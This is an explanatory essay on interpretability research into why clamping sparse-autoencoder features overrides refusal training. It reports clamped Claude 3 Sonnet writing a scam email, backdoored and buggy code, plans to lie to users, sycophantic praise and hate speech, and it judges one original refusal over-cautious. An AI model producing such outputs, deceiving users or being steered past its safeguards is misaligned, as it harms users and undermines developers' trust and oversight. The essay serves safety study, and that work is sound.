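# How clamped dictionary features override refusal training in language models

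## Features, clamping and refusal training

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Companies that offer these models as chat assistants train them to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or weapons, and the models usually do refuse. In some of these models, researchers can find a feature, a direction in the network's internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept, and clamp it (hold it at a chosen strength) while the model writes. In a few published cases, a model with a clamped feature complied with a request it would normally have refused. In the best-known case, described in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, increased the strength of a scam-email feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model wrote a scam email that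 its safety training would ordinarily have prevented.

It isn't clear why clamping a feature overrides refusal training. The feature might feed into the part of the network that produces refusals, so that changing the feature changes the refusal. Or it might push the reply towards compliance by a separate path, while the refusal signal stays on but is outweighed. Choosing between these explanations requires some knowledge of what a feature is, how holding it at a fixed value affects the rest of the network, and what refusal training changed in the model.

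### The residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. For every token, the network keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard account of it. The stream starts as the embedding, a vector that stands for the token itself. Each layer reads from the stream and adds the result of its computation back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. Components called attention heads copy information from one token's stream into another's, which is how a word early in a request can affect a reply written much later.

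Anything a layer adds to the residual stream stays available to every later layer unless one of them cancels it, so an intervention at a single layer can change the whole reply.

The stream is also crowded. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, and Elhage and colleagues point out that at layer 25 of a 50-layer transformer, the layers below contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. A space with D dimensions has room for only D mutually perpendicular directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks represent many more concepts than they have dimensions by giving each concept one of these nearly perpendicular directions, which causes some interference between concepts. If that is right, no single coordinate of the stream means much, and the meaningful directions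 have to be found another way.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, often just called a dictionary, is one way of finding them. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a very large set. For an activation x at one token, the rewriting is

x = Σ fᵢdᵢ + b + e

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, a vector of length one, and fᵢ is the feature's activation, a number that is never negative and is usually zero. The vector b is an offset that is the same for every token, and e is the error, the part of x that the dictionary fails to reproduce. To get fᵢ, the autoencoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of x, adds a constant, and replaces any negative result with zero. Its training minimises the squared length of e plus a penalty proportional to the sum of all the feature activations. The penalty leads the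 autoencoder to describe each token with few active features.

Templeton and colleagues trained three such dictionaries on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's medium-sized model from March 2024, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token, which in the largest dictionary is fewer than one in 100,000.

The autoencoder isn't told which concepts to look for, so researchers name each feature afterwards by looking at the texts on which it is most active. If those texts are nearly all about the Golden Gate Bridge, they call it the Golden Gate Bridge feature. A harm feature is active on harmful subject matter, such as drug synthesis or fraud, while a refusal feature is active on refusals, whatever the subject. Researchers can't tell from these names alone what turning a feature up will do. Anthropic's *Evaluating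 feature steering* (2024), a follow-up on the same model, describes a feature that responds to discussions of gender bias. Turning it up raised the model's score for gender bias, but it also raised the score for age bias by 13%, although the feature isn't particularly active on texts about age.

The dictionary is also incomplete. Anthropic's three dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about a third in the error term. Templeton and colleagues thought their list of features was quite likely orders of magnitude short of complete, and *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also notes that the features need not be exhaustive. Anthropic trained the dictionaries on text that contained none of the human-and-assistant dialogue Claude sees in use. The features do respond to chat prompts, but a dictionary trained this way could easily miss part of what is distinctive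 about an assistant's replies, including refusals.

### Clamping

Clamping a feature means fixing its activation at a chosen value c, whatever the input. In the sum above, the researcher replaces fⱼ, the activation of the chosen feature, with c, and leaves every other term alone, including the error. Only one term changes, so the new activation is

x′ = x + (c − fⱼ)dⱼ

and the later layers carry on from x′ as if nothing had happened.

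Suppose the feature's highest activation on a large body of ordinary text is 8. Researchers use this natural maximum as the unit for clamping, so a clamp at 10× sets c to 80. If the feature's activation on the current token is 0.5, the clamp adds a vector of length 79.5 to the stream. It adds 80 on a token where the feature was off, and 72 where the text had already driven the feature to its natural maximum. The clamp therefore adds nearly the same amount on every token, and the later layers lose whatever information the feature's rise and fall used to carry.

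The feature is normally zero on almost every token, but the clamp holds it at ten times its natural maximum on all of them, which is far from anything the model meets in ordinary use. The addition is also large compared with the rest of the vector. Templeton and colleagues scale activations so that their average squared length equals the number of dimensions. Anthropic doesn't publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, but in a model with 4,096 dimensions a typical activation would have length 64, and the clamp in the example would add a vector longer than that. Transformers normally rescale the stream to a standard size before each layer reads it. The clamped vector has a length of about 102, so rescaling reduces everything else in it to about 62% of its former strength. At 100 times the maximum, the figure would be about 8%. The example's numbers are invented, but they fit the observation that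 Claude typically produced nonsense, such as repeating the same token indefinitely, when a feature was clamped at around 100 times its maximum.

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside the range they had observed on text to get interesting results. They suspected this was because they changed one feature at a time, whereas in natural text a feature tends to be active together with several related ones. They mostly used values between −10 and 10 times the observed maximum. A negative clamp subtracts the feature's direction, which is possible even though the encoder never produces negative activations. When they clamped the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum, the model identified itself as the bridge.

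Anthropic later measured how steering affects a model's general abilities, using 29 features related to social bias and political ideology. It steered them at strengths between −20 and 20 and tested the model on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam of general knowledge. Accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that, sometimes leaving the model unusable. The post takes its method from the earlier paper, so the strengths are presumably also multiples of each feature's maximum activation. None of the 29 was a feature for crime or weapons, and the range could differ for those. If it is similar, a clamp at 5× would be at the edge of the range and one at 10× well outside it. This is a problem for many of the striking demonstrations, which use clamps outside that range.

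Anthropic clamped the feature at every token position, including those of the user's request. It lists this as a limitation because clamping may change how the model processes the request as well as how it writes the answer. So a model that answers a harmful request under a clamp may, in some sense, be answering a different request.

A clamp removes very little from the residual stream unless it is negative. The layers before the clamped one process the text as usual, and their output stays in the stream. If they already represented the request as harmful along another direction, that representation survives the clamp, though rescaling makes it weaker relative to the total.

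### Refusal training

Pretraining, the long first phase of a model's training, teaches it to predict the next token across an enormous range of text, including scams, abuse and accounts of crimes. Templeton and colleagues remark that pretraining on such data should be expected to produce features for these things. Safety training comes afterwards and teaches the model how to respond. It does not have to remove what the model learned about these subjects, so the features are not evidence that the safety training is faulty.

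Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe how OpenAI trained its earlier models to refuse harmful requests. The developers sorted requests into two groups and trained the model to comply fully with one and refuse the other outright. In the first stage, supervised training, they paired prompts with the replies they wanted and adjusted the model's weights to make those replies more likely. For a harmful prompt, the reply was a refusal, and for OpenAI's reasoning models it came with a written chain of reasoning about the company's policy. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own replies, a grader scored them, and training shifted the weights towards replies that scored well.

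Some developers add a preference stage between the two, or use one instead of reinforcement learning. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes the common version, direct preference optimisation, which tunes the model on pairs of replies, one chosen and one rejected, without a separate reward model.

All of these stages score text, not activations in the residual stream. The supervised stage compares the model's output with a target, the preference stage compares two replies, and the reward models that Yuan and colleagues describe take only the prompt and the final response as input. Training changes the activations only indirectly, by changing the weights, and any internal computation that gives the right replies on the training prompts scores equally well. Even so, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) found that different training methods lead models to compute refusal differently.

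Ordinary refusal training gives no direct reason to expect a model to keep refusing when a feature is clamped. Training rewarded the model for refusing in internal states that real prompts produce. Those never included the state in the worked example, where one feature is held at ten times its natural maximum on every token. Whether the model still refuses in that state depends on how well its training generalises.

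Refusal training works well on the kinds of requests it was designed for. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developers released the intermediate stages. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the pretrained model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. For the instruction-following version, the rate fell to 3.0% after supervised tuning, rose after preference tuning, and fell to 3.9% after reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, AILuminate, the same version's rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and ended at 9.8%. In this family, supervised tuning seems to account for most of the reduction. The 61% of the pretrained model's replies that were not unsafe shouldn't all be counted as refusals, since a model that rambles or changes the subject also fails to give an unsafe answer.

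Newer training methods make "refusal" harder to define. For GPT-5, OpenAI moved to an approach Yuan and colleagues call safe-completions, where the reward is a safety score multiplied by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. A clearly unsafe reply gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little because it isn't helpful. The model learns to answer in full, to give general guidance without the dangerous detail, or to decline and suggest something else. In the middle case, whether the model refused has no yes-or-no answer, and a clamp could move the reply from general guidance to operational detail without overriding a refusal.

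### The refusal direction

Refusal seems to have a fairly simple form inside many models, although training doesn't require this. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open chat models and found a "refusal direction" in the residual stream of each. Removing this direction largely stops refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests. The direction is found by comparing the model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions, without a dictionary, so it need not match any single feature that a sparse autoencoder finds. Researchers can clamp a harm feature and measure whether the signal along the refusal direction goes down.

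### Three results that look alike

People describe quite different experimental outcomes as a feature "overriding" a model's safety training.

A clamp overrides refusal training when the model refuses a request without the clamp but answers the same request with it. The usual example is a request for a scam email. Demonstrating an override requires both the refusal without the clamp and a coherent clamped reply that does what the user asked.

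Clamping a feature can also worsen the model's answer to a request it would not have refused. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature for unsafe code at 5×, Claude wrote a program with a buffer overflow, a classic security bug, which it did not do without the clamp. Clamping therefore changed a safety-relevant behaviour, but the user had asked for ordinary code, which the model would have supplied either way. There was no refusal to override, so the result is not evidence about how refusals work.

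Clamping a feature may also stop refusals by damaging the model's abilities in general. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) shows this kind of damage separately from any loss of refusals, because its clamp was meant to increase them. The researchers turned up a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to make it safer. On WildGuard, a benchmark that includes prompts built to get around safety training, the share of unsafe prompts the model refused rose from 58% to 91% with the feature fixed at an activation of 10, and to 96% at 12. (These are raw activation values, not multiples of a maximum.) Over the same two steps, its MMLU score fell from 68.8% to 58.6% and then to 36.0%, on a test where guessing gets 25%. The model refused none of the MMLU questions, so its score fell because it answered more of them incorrectly.

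Researchers often count refusals by searching the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which makes a breakdown easy to mistake for an override. A model that repeats one word forever uses none of these phrases, so it is scored as fully compliant. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add a second score, from a separate model that judges whether the reply contains harmful content. The two scores work better together because refusals fall in both cases, but harmful content rises in an override and mostly doesn't in a breakdown, since gibberish is rarely dangerous. With the buggy code, the refusal count doesn't change.

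Refusal rates alone can be misleading. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature reduced refusals to nearly zero on both safe and unsafe prompts, and concludes that random steering disrupts the model indiscriminately. That may well be right, but the unsteered models also rarely refused safe prompts, so a low refusal rate on those prompts doesn't show that steering disrupted the model. Settling the question would require reading the replies or testing the model's general ability.

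These outcomes can overlap. Between 5× and 10×, a model may be somewhat damaged but still fluent enough to write the email, which makes it hard to tell whether the scam feature or the damage removed the refusal. One way to find out is to push the same model equally hard along a direction unrelated to scams and see whether it still refuses.

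## Upstream of refusal or competing with it: what each account predicts

When Templeton and colleagues turned up a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active on scam emails, the model complied with a request to write one. This is surprising, because turning up the feature ought to make refusal more likely. The model can hardly refuse a request for a scam unless something in its activations marks the request as a scam, and this feature looks like a good candidate.

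At least one assumption behind that expectation has to be wrong. The feature might play no part in refusals. It might cause refusals at ordinary strengths but have a different effect at ten times its maximum. Or the clamp might have worked simply because it was so large, in which case the feature's connection to scams hardly matters.

### Four accounts

On the trigger account, the feature is upstream of refusal. When it is active, later layers add to the refusal signal, which is the residual stream's component along the refusal direction. Clamping the feature up should produce more refusals, even of harmless requests, and clamping it down should produce fewer.

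Chat models do seem to have a direction that acts upstream of refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones and called the result the harmfulness direction. When they added it to the tokens of harmless requests, Llama 3 (8B) refused 94% of them at the best layer. This direction is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction (their cosine similarity is about 0.1 in Llama 2). The researchers also asked the model, after each request, to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers on harmless requests towards "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". The harmfulness direction therefore seems to change how the model judges the request, which then leads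 to refusal. However, the effect on refusals was much weaker in Llama 2 and Qwen2, and the researchers added only the ordinary gap between harmful and harmless requests, a much smaller change than a 10× clamp.

On the competitor account, the feature pushes the reply towards scam text by a separate path, and this push can outweigh the refusal signal, which stays active. Pretraining is a reason to expect such a path, because text that begins like a scam email usually continues like one. Clamping the feature to a high value should produce compliance once the push is strong enough to outweigh the refusal signal. Clamping it to a low value should make little difference to a request the model already refuses.

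Ding, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe a competition of this kind in *REINS*. They tested methods that steer sparse-autoencoder features on 900 harmful requests disguised as plausible tasks, and found that existing methods did not reliably produce refusals. Their explanation is that strengthening refusal can be too weak while the path to the harmful reply remains active. Harmful replies fell substantially when they switched off the features supporting the harmful reply and, separately, turned up features for refusing. They tested base versions of Qwen3.5, which were released without the full training of a chat assistant, so the result supports competition between two replies but is weaker evidence about what refusal training does.

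On the suppressor account, the clamped feature lowers the refusal signal. Some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training) also do this. Zhao and colleagues found that optimised strings of tokens and adversarial prompt templates generally pushed the refusal signal below zero, while the harmfulness signal sometimes stayed high. It would be odd for a scam feature to lower the refusal signal at its natural strength, since the model refuses scams. The account is more plausible if the suppression appears only when the feature is clamped far outside its natural range.

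The last account, general disruption, is that the clamp damages the later layers' computation and refusal is one of the things that breaks. If so, an equally large push in a random direction should reduce refusal about as much.

| Account | Feature clamped up | Feature clamped down | Refusal signal during the upward clamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More refusals, even of harmless requests | Fewer refusals | Rises |
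| Competitor | Fewer refusals, replies on the feature's subject | Little change | Stays on |
| Suppressor | Fewer refusals | More refusals, if there is room for more | Falls |
| General disruption | Fewer refusals, worse text | Much the same as clamping up | Unpredictable, and similar under a random push |

Refusal counts can provide evidence against the simple trigger account, but they do not easily show whether a feature competes with refusal or suppresses it. Both accounts predict that the model complies when the feature is clamped upward. They differ on the downward clamp, but the three chat models that Zhao and colleagues tested already refused 96% to 100% of a standard set of harmful requests, so the rate could hardly rise. Borderline requests would make a better test.

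### Features that register the input and features that shape the output

The expectation about the scam feature is based on the texts that activate it, which may not predict its effect on the reply well. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which mainly capture patterns in what the model reads, from output features, which mainly influence the tokens it generates.

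The input and output scores use the same list for each feature, the 20 tokens its direction promotes most when passed through the final step that converts the residual stream into token scores. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. The output score measures how much more likely the best-ranked token on the list becomes when the feature is turned up after a neutral opening ("In my experience,"). The feature is increased by ten times the activation of whichever feature was strongest on the prompt.

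Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the network, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. One layer 8 feature, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When it was strongly amplified, the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary", and wrote nothing about anything primary. Discarding features with low output scores made steering two to three times as effective on a public benchmark.

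Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found a similar gap without using a dictionary. In Llama 3.1 (8B), the direction that best detected deception was not the one that best steered it. The same was true for high-stakes situations, but the pattern reversed for sycophancy, so it does not always hold. They also found that a steering direction's effects on the model's perception and behaviour can directly conflict. For scams, the corresponding question is whether a clamp makes the model classify more things as scams or write more scams.

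One feature can both respond to a concept in what the model reads and change what the model writes next. Arad and colleagues found a few hybrids with high scores on both measures, and these often steered the model towards words that follow the concept, such as "lenses" for a "contact" feature. Templeton and colleagues describe a clearer case in a feature that is active on errors in code. Clamping it to 3× its maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet produce an error message for a correct program. Clamping it to −5× made the model give a faulty program the output it would have had without the fault.

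The scam feature is hard to place on this scale. Anthropic's dictionaries cover the middle layer, and in Gemma 2 the middle-layer features scored low on both measures. Both scores also depend on a short list of words, and scams can be described in almost any vocabulary, so a feature could respond to scams and encourage them while scoring badly on both. The evidence from Arad and colleagues covers one model family and one feature at a time. It undermines the inference from "active on scams" to "helps refuse scams", but it doesn't show what the scam feature does.

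### A toy model

A small invented model shows how a feature could trigger refusals at natural strength and defeat them when clamped. Its numbers are chosen for illustration and describe no real network. Let F be the feature's strength in natural maxima. The feature feeds two scores:

refusal score R = min(5F, 5)

compliance score C = 2 + 0.5F

The probability of refusal depends on the difference between them:

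P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R − C))

The refusal score rises steeply with F and stops at 5. The compliance score rises a tenth as fast and never stops.

| F | Refusal score | Compliance score | P(refuse) | P(refuse) without the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 0.62 | more than 0.99 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 0.50 | more than 0.99 |
| 10 | 5 | 7 | 0.12 | more than 0.99 |

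With the feature off, the toy model usually complies. A real scam request brings F to about 1, and the model refuses. Beyond that point the refusal score stops rising while the compliance score keeps climbing, and the two are equal at F = 6. At F = 10 the model is as likely to comply as it is with the feature off.

The override happens in the toy model only because the refusal score is capped. Without the cap, R − C equals 4.5F − 2, which grows with F, so no clamp, however strong, produces an override. A cap is reasonable to the extent that ordinary text never takes F above 1, so training never rewarded a larger refusal score. But the compliance score could level off too, and if it stopped at 4, the probability of refusal would never fall below 0.73 for any F above 1. The toy model shows that the scam result is compatible with a feature that normally causes refusals, but it is not evidence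 that real networks cap the refusal path but not the compliance path.

The toy example also shows why the trigger and competitor accounts don't exclude each other. Its feature is a trigger up to F = 1 and a competitor above that. The refusal rate is the same at F = 0 and F = 10, but the refusal score is 0 at F = 0, where refusal isn't triggered, and 5 at F = 10, where it is triggered but outcompeted. A researcher who tried only one strength, or who only counted refusals, would miss that the feature plays both roles.

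### What a clamp at one layer can reveal

A downward clamp at the middle layer is a weak test of whether a concept causes refusal, because it changes only later computation. Zhao and colleagues found strong refusal signals in the early layers of Llama 3 and Qwen2, and in Llama 3 the refusal direction was most effective at layer 11 of 32. If the refusal signal is partly in place by the middle layer, a downward clamp there comes too late to remove it, and the model would keep refusing even if the same concept had caused the refusal a few layers earlier.

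Dictionaries often split one concept into several similar features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that features pointing close to the direction that best detects a behaviour tend to steer about equally well, including some that the usual statistical ranking leaves out. Turning down one scam feature may therefore leave others with the same effect.

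A downward clamp that changes nothing is weak evidence against the trigger account. An upward clamp that changes the refusal signal in later layers is better evidence for it, because it shows that the feature's direction can affect that signal. The feature may not do so in ordinary use, though, since a vector that large may have effects the natural feature never has. Templeton and colleagues met a similar limit when the middle layer exposed no interesting intermediate steps for some prompts. They suspected that most of the relevant computation happened before or after that layer.

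The clamp can affect the early layers only through the tokens the model writes, which are fed back in as input. Once the clamp has changed the first few words of the reply, every layer is processing the start of a compliant reply.

### Prompt tokens, reply tokens or both

Anthropic's clamp covered every token, so the scam result does not show whether the feature changed how Claude read the request or how it wrote the reply. Another experiment shows how much a clamp can change the reading. Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature that is active on functions that add numbers at 5× while Claude worked out the output of a short program that multiplied 1 by 2. Claude answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum.

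A trigger should act mainly through the request, where Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction, while a competitor should act mainly through the reply, the only place Ding and colleagues intervene. Suppose that in the toy model the refusal score depended on F at the request and the compliance score on F at the reply. For a real scam request, clamping F at 10 only in the request would leave the refusal score at 5 and the compliance score at about 2, for a refusal probability of 0.95. Clamping F only in the reply would give 0.12.

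A clamp applied only to the reply's tokens cannot affect the reply's first word, because the model produces that word from the last token of the prompt. This may matter less when the first word is "I", which could open either a refusal or an answer.

A few fixed markers between the request and the reply show a chat model where the user's turn ends. When Zhao and colleagues removed them, Llama 3's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9%, and Llama 2's fell from 100% to 85.3%. Researchers who clamp features on "the prompt" should specify whether that includes these markers.

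### Reading the refusal signal during the clamp

Measuring the refusal signal while the clamp is on best separates the accounts. Researchers would run the same request with and without the clamp and compare the signal in the layers after the clamped one. A rise favours the trigger account, a fall favours the suppressor account, and a signal that stays on while the model complies favours the competitor account.

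The last token of the prompt is the natural place to measure the refusal signal, and *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) also takes its refusal score there. By then the model has processed the whole request but written nothing. A few words into a scam email, the signal would probably be low whatever had caused the model to write it.

However, the activations at that token encode more than refusal. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* also trained a linear classifier on them to distinguish ten categories of harm, and the classifier averaged 0.937 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. A refusal direction computed by comparing harmful with harmless requests could therefore pick up some of the subject matter, and a scam clamp might raise the reading along that direction just by adding scam content. Zhao and colleagues avoid much of this problem by comparing requests the model refused with requests it accepted.

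The size of the clamp also distorts measurements of the refusal signal. In the earlier example, where rescaling left everything else at about 62% of its strength, a refusal signal of 10 would still measure 10 in the raw stream, but the later layers would receive about 6.2. The raw value fits a feature that competes with refusal, while the rescaled value fits one that partly suppresses it. Adding a random vector of the same length shows how much of the loss is due to size alone. The feature may also point slightly against the refusal direction. With a cosine similarity of −0.1, a clamp that adds a vector of length 80 would lower the raw signal by 8 before any later layer acts.

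If the refusal signal does fall, measuring harmfulness at the last token of the request, as Zhao and colleagues do, helps to explain why. If the harmfulness signal falls too, the clamp has probably changed how the model represents the request, as persuasive jailbreaks did in some of their cases. If it stays high, the clamp has acted on refusal more directly.

A fall in the refusal signal could still be a side effect of the clamp and not the reason the model wrote the scam email. To test this, researchers could keep the clamp on, restore the signal to its unclamped value, and see whether the model refuses again. They would have to restore it exactly, because Arditi and colleagues showed that adding enough of the refusal direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests.

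## Claude 3 Sonnet: features for scam emails, insecure code and hate speech

The claim that a clamped feature can defeat safety training comes from Templeton and colleagues, who published their results on an Anthropic research site on 21 May 2024 and posted them to arXiv in May 2026. They mainly wanted to find out whether dictionary learning would work on a large commercial model, since Anthropic's earlier study had used a one-layer transformer. They clamped features to check the names they had given them. If a feature stands for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, turning it up should make the model mention the bridge. They report that clamping can also get around the model's safeguards.

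*Scaling Monosemanticity* studied the version of Claude 3 Sonnet that Anthropic's customers were using at the time, so the refusals it reports come from a model whose safety training was complete. The paper calls its safety results preliminary and warns against inferring much from the mere existence of a feature, because a model can have a feature for lying without telling lies.

Their results on safety-relevant features differ a good deal in how much they reveal about refusals.

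| Feature | Clamp (× natural maximum) | Refusal shown without the clamp? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam emails | 10 | Yes | An urgent appeal for money |
| Unsafe code | 5 | No | A program with a memory bug |
| Backdoors in code | Not given | No | A program containing a backdoor |
| Secrecy | 5 | No | A plan to lie to the user |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | No | Extravagant praise for a false claim |
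| Hatred and slurs | 20 | No | Abuse alternating with self-condemnation |
| Biological weapons | No clamp reported | No | None |
| General harm | No clamp reported | Yes | Largest contribution to the word "cannot" |

### A request for money

In the scam experiment, the user asked Claude to write an email asking someone to send the user money, without mentioning any deception. Claude declined, saying that writing such an email would be unethical, and potentially illegal without a legitimate reason, and that requesting money under false pretences is fraud. With the scam-email feature clamped at 10× its natural maximum, Claude wrote the email. The email cited unforeseen circumstances, asked the recipient to transfer a million dollars immediately, and promised repayment with interest.

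This is an override in the strict sense, and the only one among the paper's published clamping results.

Anthropic described the experiment differently in its public summary. According to the summary, Claude normally refuses to generate a scam email when asked, but asking the same question with the feature turned up strongly enough "overcomes Claude's harmlessness training". The published prompt does not ask for a scam email. Anthropic may well have tried a more explicit request too, but the published exchange shows only that Claude treated an ambiguous request as fraud and complied with it under the clamp.

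People email relatives for help with the rent, customers for overdue payments and strangers for donations, and a good assistant would help with any of those emails, or at least ask what the money was for. The refusal was therefore probably over-cautious, which makes it a poor guide to how well refusal training holds up on harmful requests. Training may have left the model close to undecided on this request, in which case a fairly weak intervention would have been enough to change its answer. An explicit request for a fraudulent message would be a harder test.

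Under the clamp, Claude agreed to write the email, and the email reads like a scam. An ordinary reply to the same request would probably have named a modest sum and left a blank for the reason. Only the change from refusing to agreeing concerns refusal training. The change in content shows that the feature promotes scam-like text, as its name suggests, and would probably have appeared in any email Claude agreed to write under the clamp.

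A single pair of replies is also thin evidence that the clamp caused the agreement. Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and help on the next. Suppose Claude refuses this request with probability p, and the clamp has no effect on whether it refuses. Then the chance of getting a refusal without the clamp and an email with it is

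p × (1 − p)

Even if the clamp had no effect, one sample without it and one with it could show a refusal and then a scam email. The chance of this is about 1% if Claude refuses 99% of the time, and 25% if it refuses half the time, as it might for a borderline request. Templeton and colleagues report no success rate, only that the clamp "can" cause the model to write the email, and they chose which example to print. The effect is probably real, because a 10× clamp adds a large vector, but the clamp might produce the email every time or one time in five.

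Even so, the result counts against the simplest version of the trigger account, under which the clamp should make the refusal firmer. General disruption is also a poor explanation, since the email is fluent and on the feature's subject. The competitor and suppressor accounts remain, but a reply alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Templeton and colleagues also don't report setting the feature to zero on the original prompt, which might have shown whether Claude's refusal depended on the feature.

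The texts that activate the scam email feature most include letters promising enormous transfers of money, but also someone's remark in an online chat that a message looks a bit spammy. Anthropic supposes that the feature helps Claude recognise scam emails and warn users not to answer them. If so, the feature covers warnings about scams as well as scams, and clamping it might have been expected to produce a longer lecture on fraud. Perhaps it produced a scam email instead because the prompt asked for an email, and the feature then determined what kind of email it would be. If this guess is right, the same clamp would produce warnings when a user asked whether to trust a suspicious message. That would be easy to test, and the result would help to show whether the feature drives the model to commit fraud or only brings up the subject.

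### Code, secrecy and flattery

Templeton and colleagues found the unsafe-code feature in their smallest dictionary. They ran a small set of secure and vulnerable programs through the model and trained a linear classifier on the feature activations to tell them apart. The feature activates on security vulnerabilities in code and on pictures of people bypassing security measures.

The example program copies the phrase "Hello, World!" into a newly reserved block of memory and prints it. In the programming language C, a piece of text ends with an extra byte that marks where it stops, so the phrase's 13 characters need 14 bytes. Without the clamp, Claude reserved 14 bytes and released the memory at the end. With the feature clamped at 5×, Claude never released the memory and reserved only 13 bytes, so the copy runs one byte past the end of the block. It also left out the line break after the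 printed phrase, which has nothing to do with security. This suggests that the feature may promote careless code in general, though one short program can't establish this.

The clamp overrode no refusal here, but it might have overridden training in a looser sense. Developers fine-tune chat models to give replies that people prefer, which should favour working code, and the clamped Claude wrote code that doesn't quite work. However, a model fresh from pretraining also writes correct code much of the time, and the clamp would presumably make its code worse too. To show that the clamp undid something Claude learned in fine-tuning, researchers would have to compare its effect on the model before and after fine-tuning.

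The backdoor result is closer to a real safety failure. The feature activates on discussions of backdoors, which are hidden ways into a computer system, and on images of hidden cameras and jewellery with concealed USB drives. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it, Claude wrote a program that opens a network port and sends the user's input to it. The program included helpful comments and variable names like "socket_backdoor".

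A model trying to sabotage its user would be unlikely to label the sabotage, so the feature seems more likely to have brought the topic of backdoors into the program. The bridge feature similarly made Claude describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues don't report the clamp's strength or Claude's reply without it, so the example doesn't show whether Claude would otherwise have refused the request.

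Two more experiments concern honesty. With a feature for secrecy and discreetness clamped at 5×, Claude used its scratchpad, where it reasons before replying, to plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. With a feature for sycophantic praise also at 5×, it told a user who claimed to have invented the saying "Stop and smell the roses" that they were an unmatched genius. Without the clamp, it had politely explained that the saying dates back to at least the 1800s. Developers try to train assistants to be honest, so both clamps may have worked against safety training in a broad sense, but neither experiment involves a request that Claude would have refused.

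Clamping can also correct a fault that remains after training. When Templeton and colleagues asked Claude to forget a word, it claimed to have done so, although transformers can't forget on request. Among the features active just before the reply, they found one for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When they clamped it at 2× at that point, Claude revealed the word and explained that it could not forget it. Turning up a feature for openness and honesty also produced a truthful answer.

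So clamps can push a model towards behaviour its developers wanted as well as away from it. This makes it less likely that the scam clamp worked through a special weakness in refusal training. Steering a reply towards a feature's subject may be enough, whatever behaviour training favours. Researchers also can't tell much about how strong the opposing training was from a clamp's success unless they find the smallest clamp that works. It would be useful to know, for example, if changing a false claim about forgetting took 2× and getting past a refusal took 10×, but the paper doesn't give a minimum strength for the scam email.

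### Hate speech at 20×

When Templeton and colleagues clamped the more hateful bias-related features, Claude wrote hateful screeds. They stress that this doesn't mean the model would produce racist text in normal operation, and suggest the clamp might be thought of as forcing the model to do something it has been trained to resist strongly.

In "Scaling Monosemanticity", researchers clamped a feature for hatred and slurs to 20× its maximum activation, twice the top of the range they typically used. Claude alternated between racist abuse and hatred of itself for producing it. It called its own text hate speech from "a deplorable bot" and wrote that it should be eliminated from the internet. The researchers found the response unnerving, partly because the self-criticism suggested "an internal conflict of sorts".

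This output looks more like direct evidence of competition than anything else in the paper. The clamp adds nearly the same vector at every token, so it can't by itself explain why the reply switches back and forth. But the text Claude has just written varies and feeds back into the model as input. A passage of abuse could strengthen whatever internal signal marks text as hateful, until that signal outweighs the clamp for a sentence or two. Once Claude has written some condemnation, the signal could weaken and the clamp could dominate again. In the toy model, this would correspond to the refusal and compliance scores crossing repeatedly.

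The output also shows that Claude still recognised racist text as racist while the feature was clamped. It could not have done so if the clamp had broken the model completely or had worked by making hateful content seem harmless.

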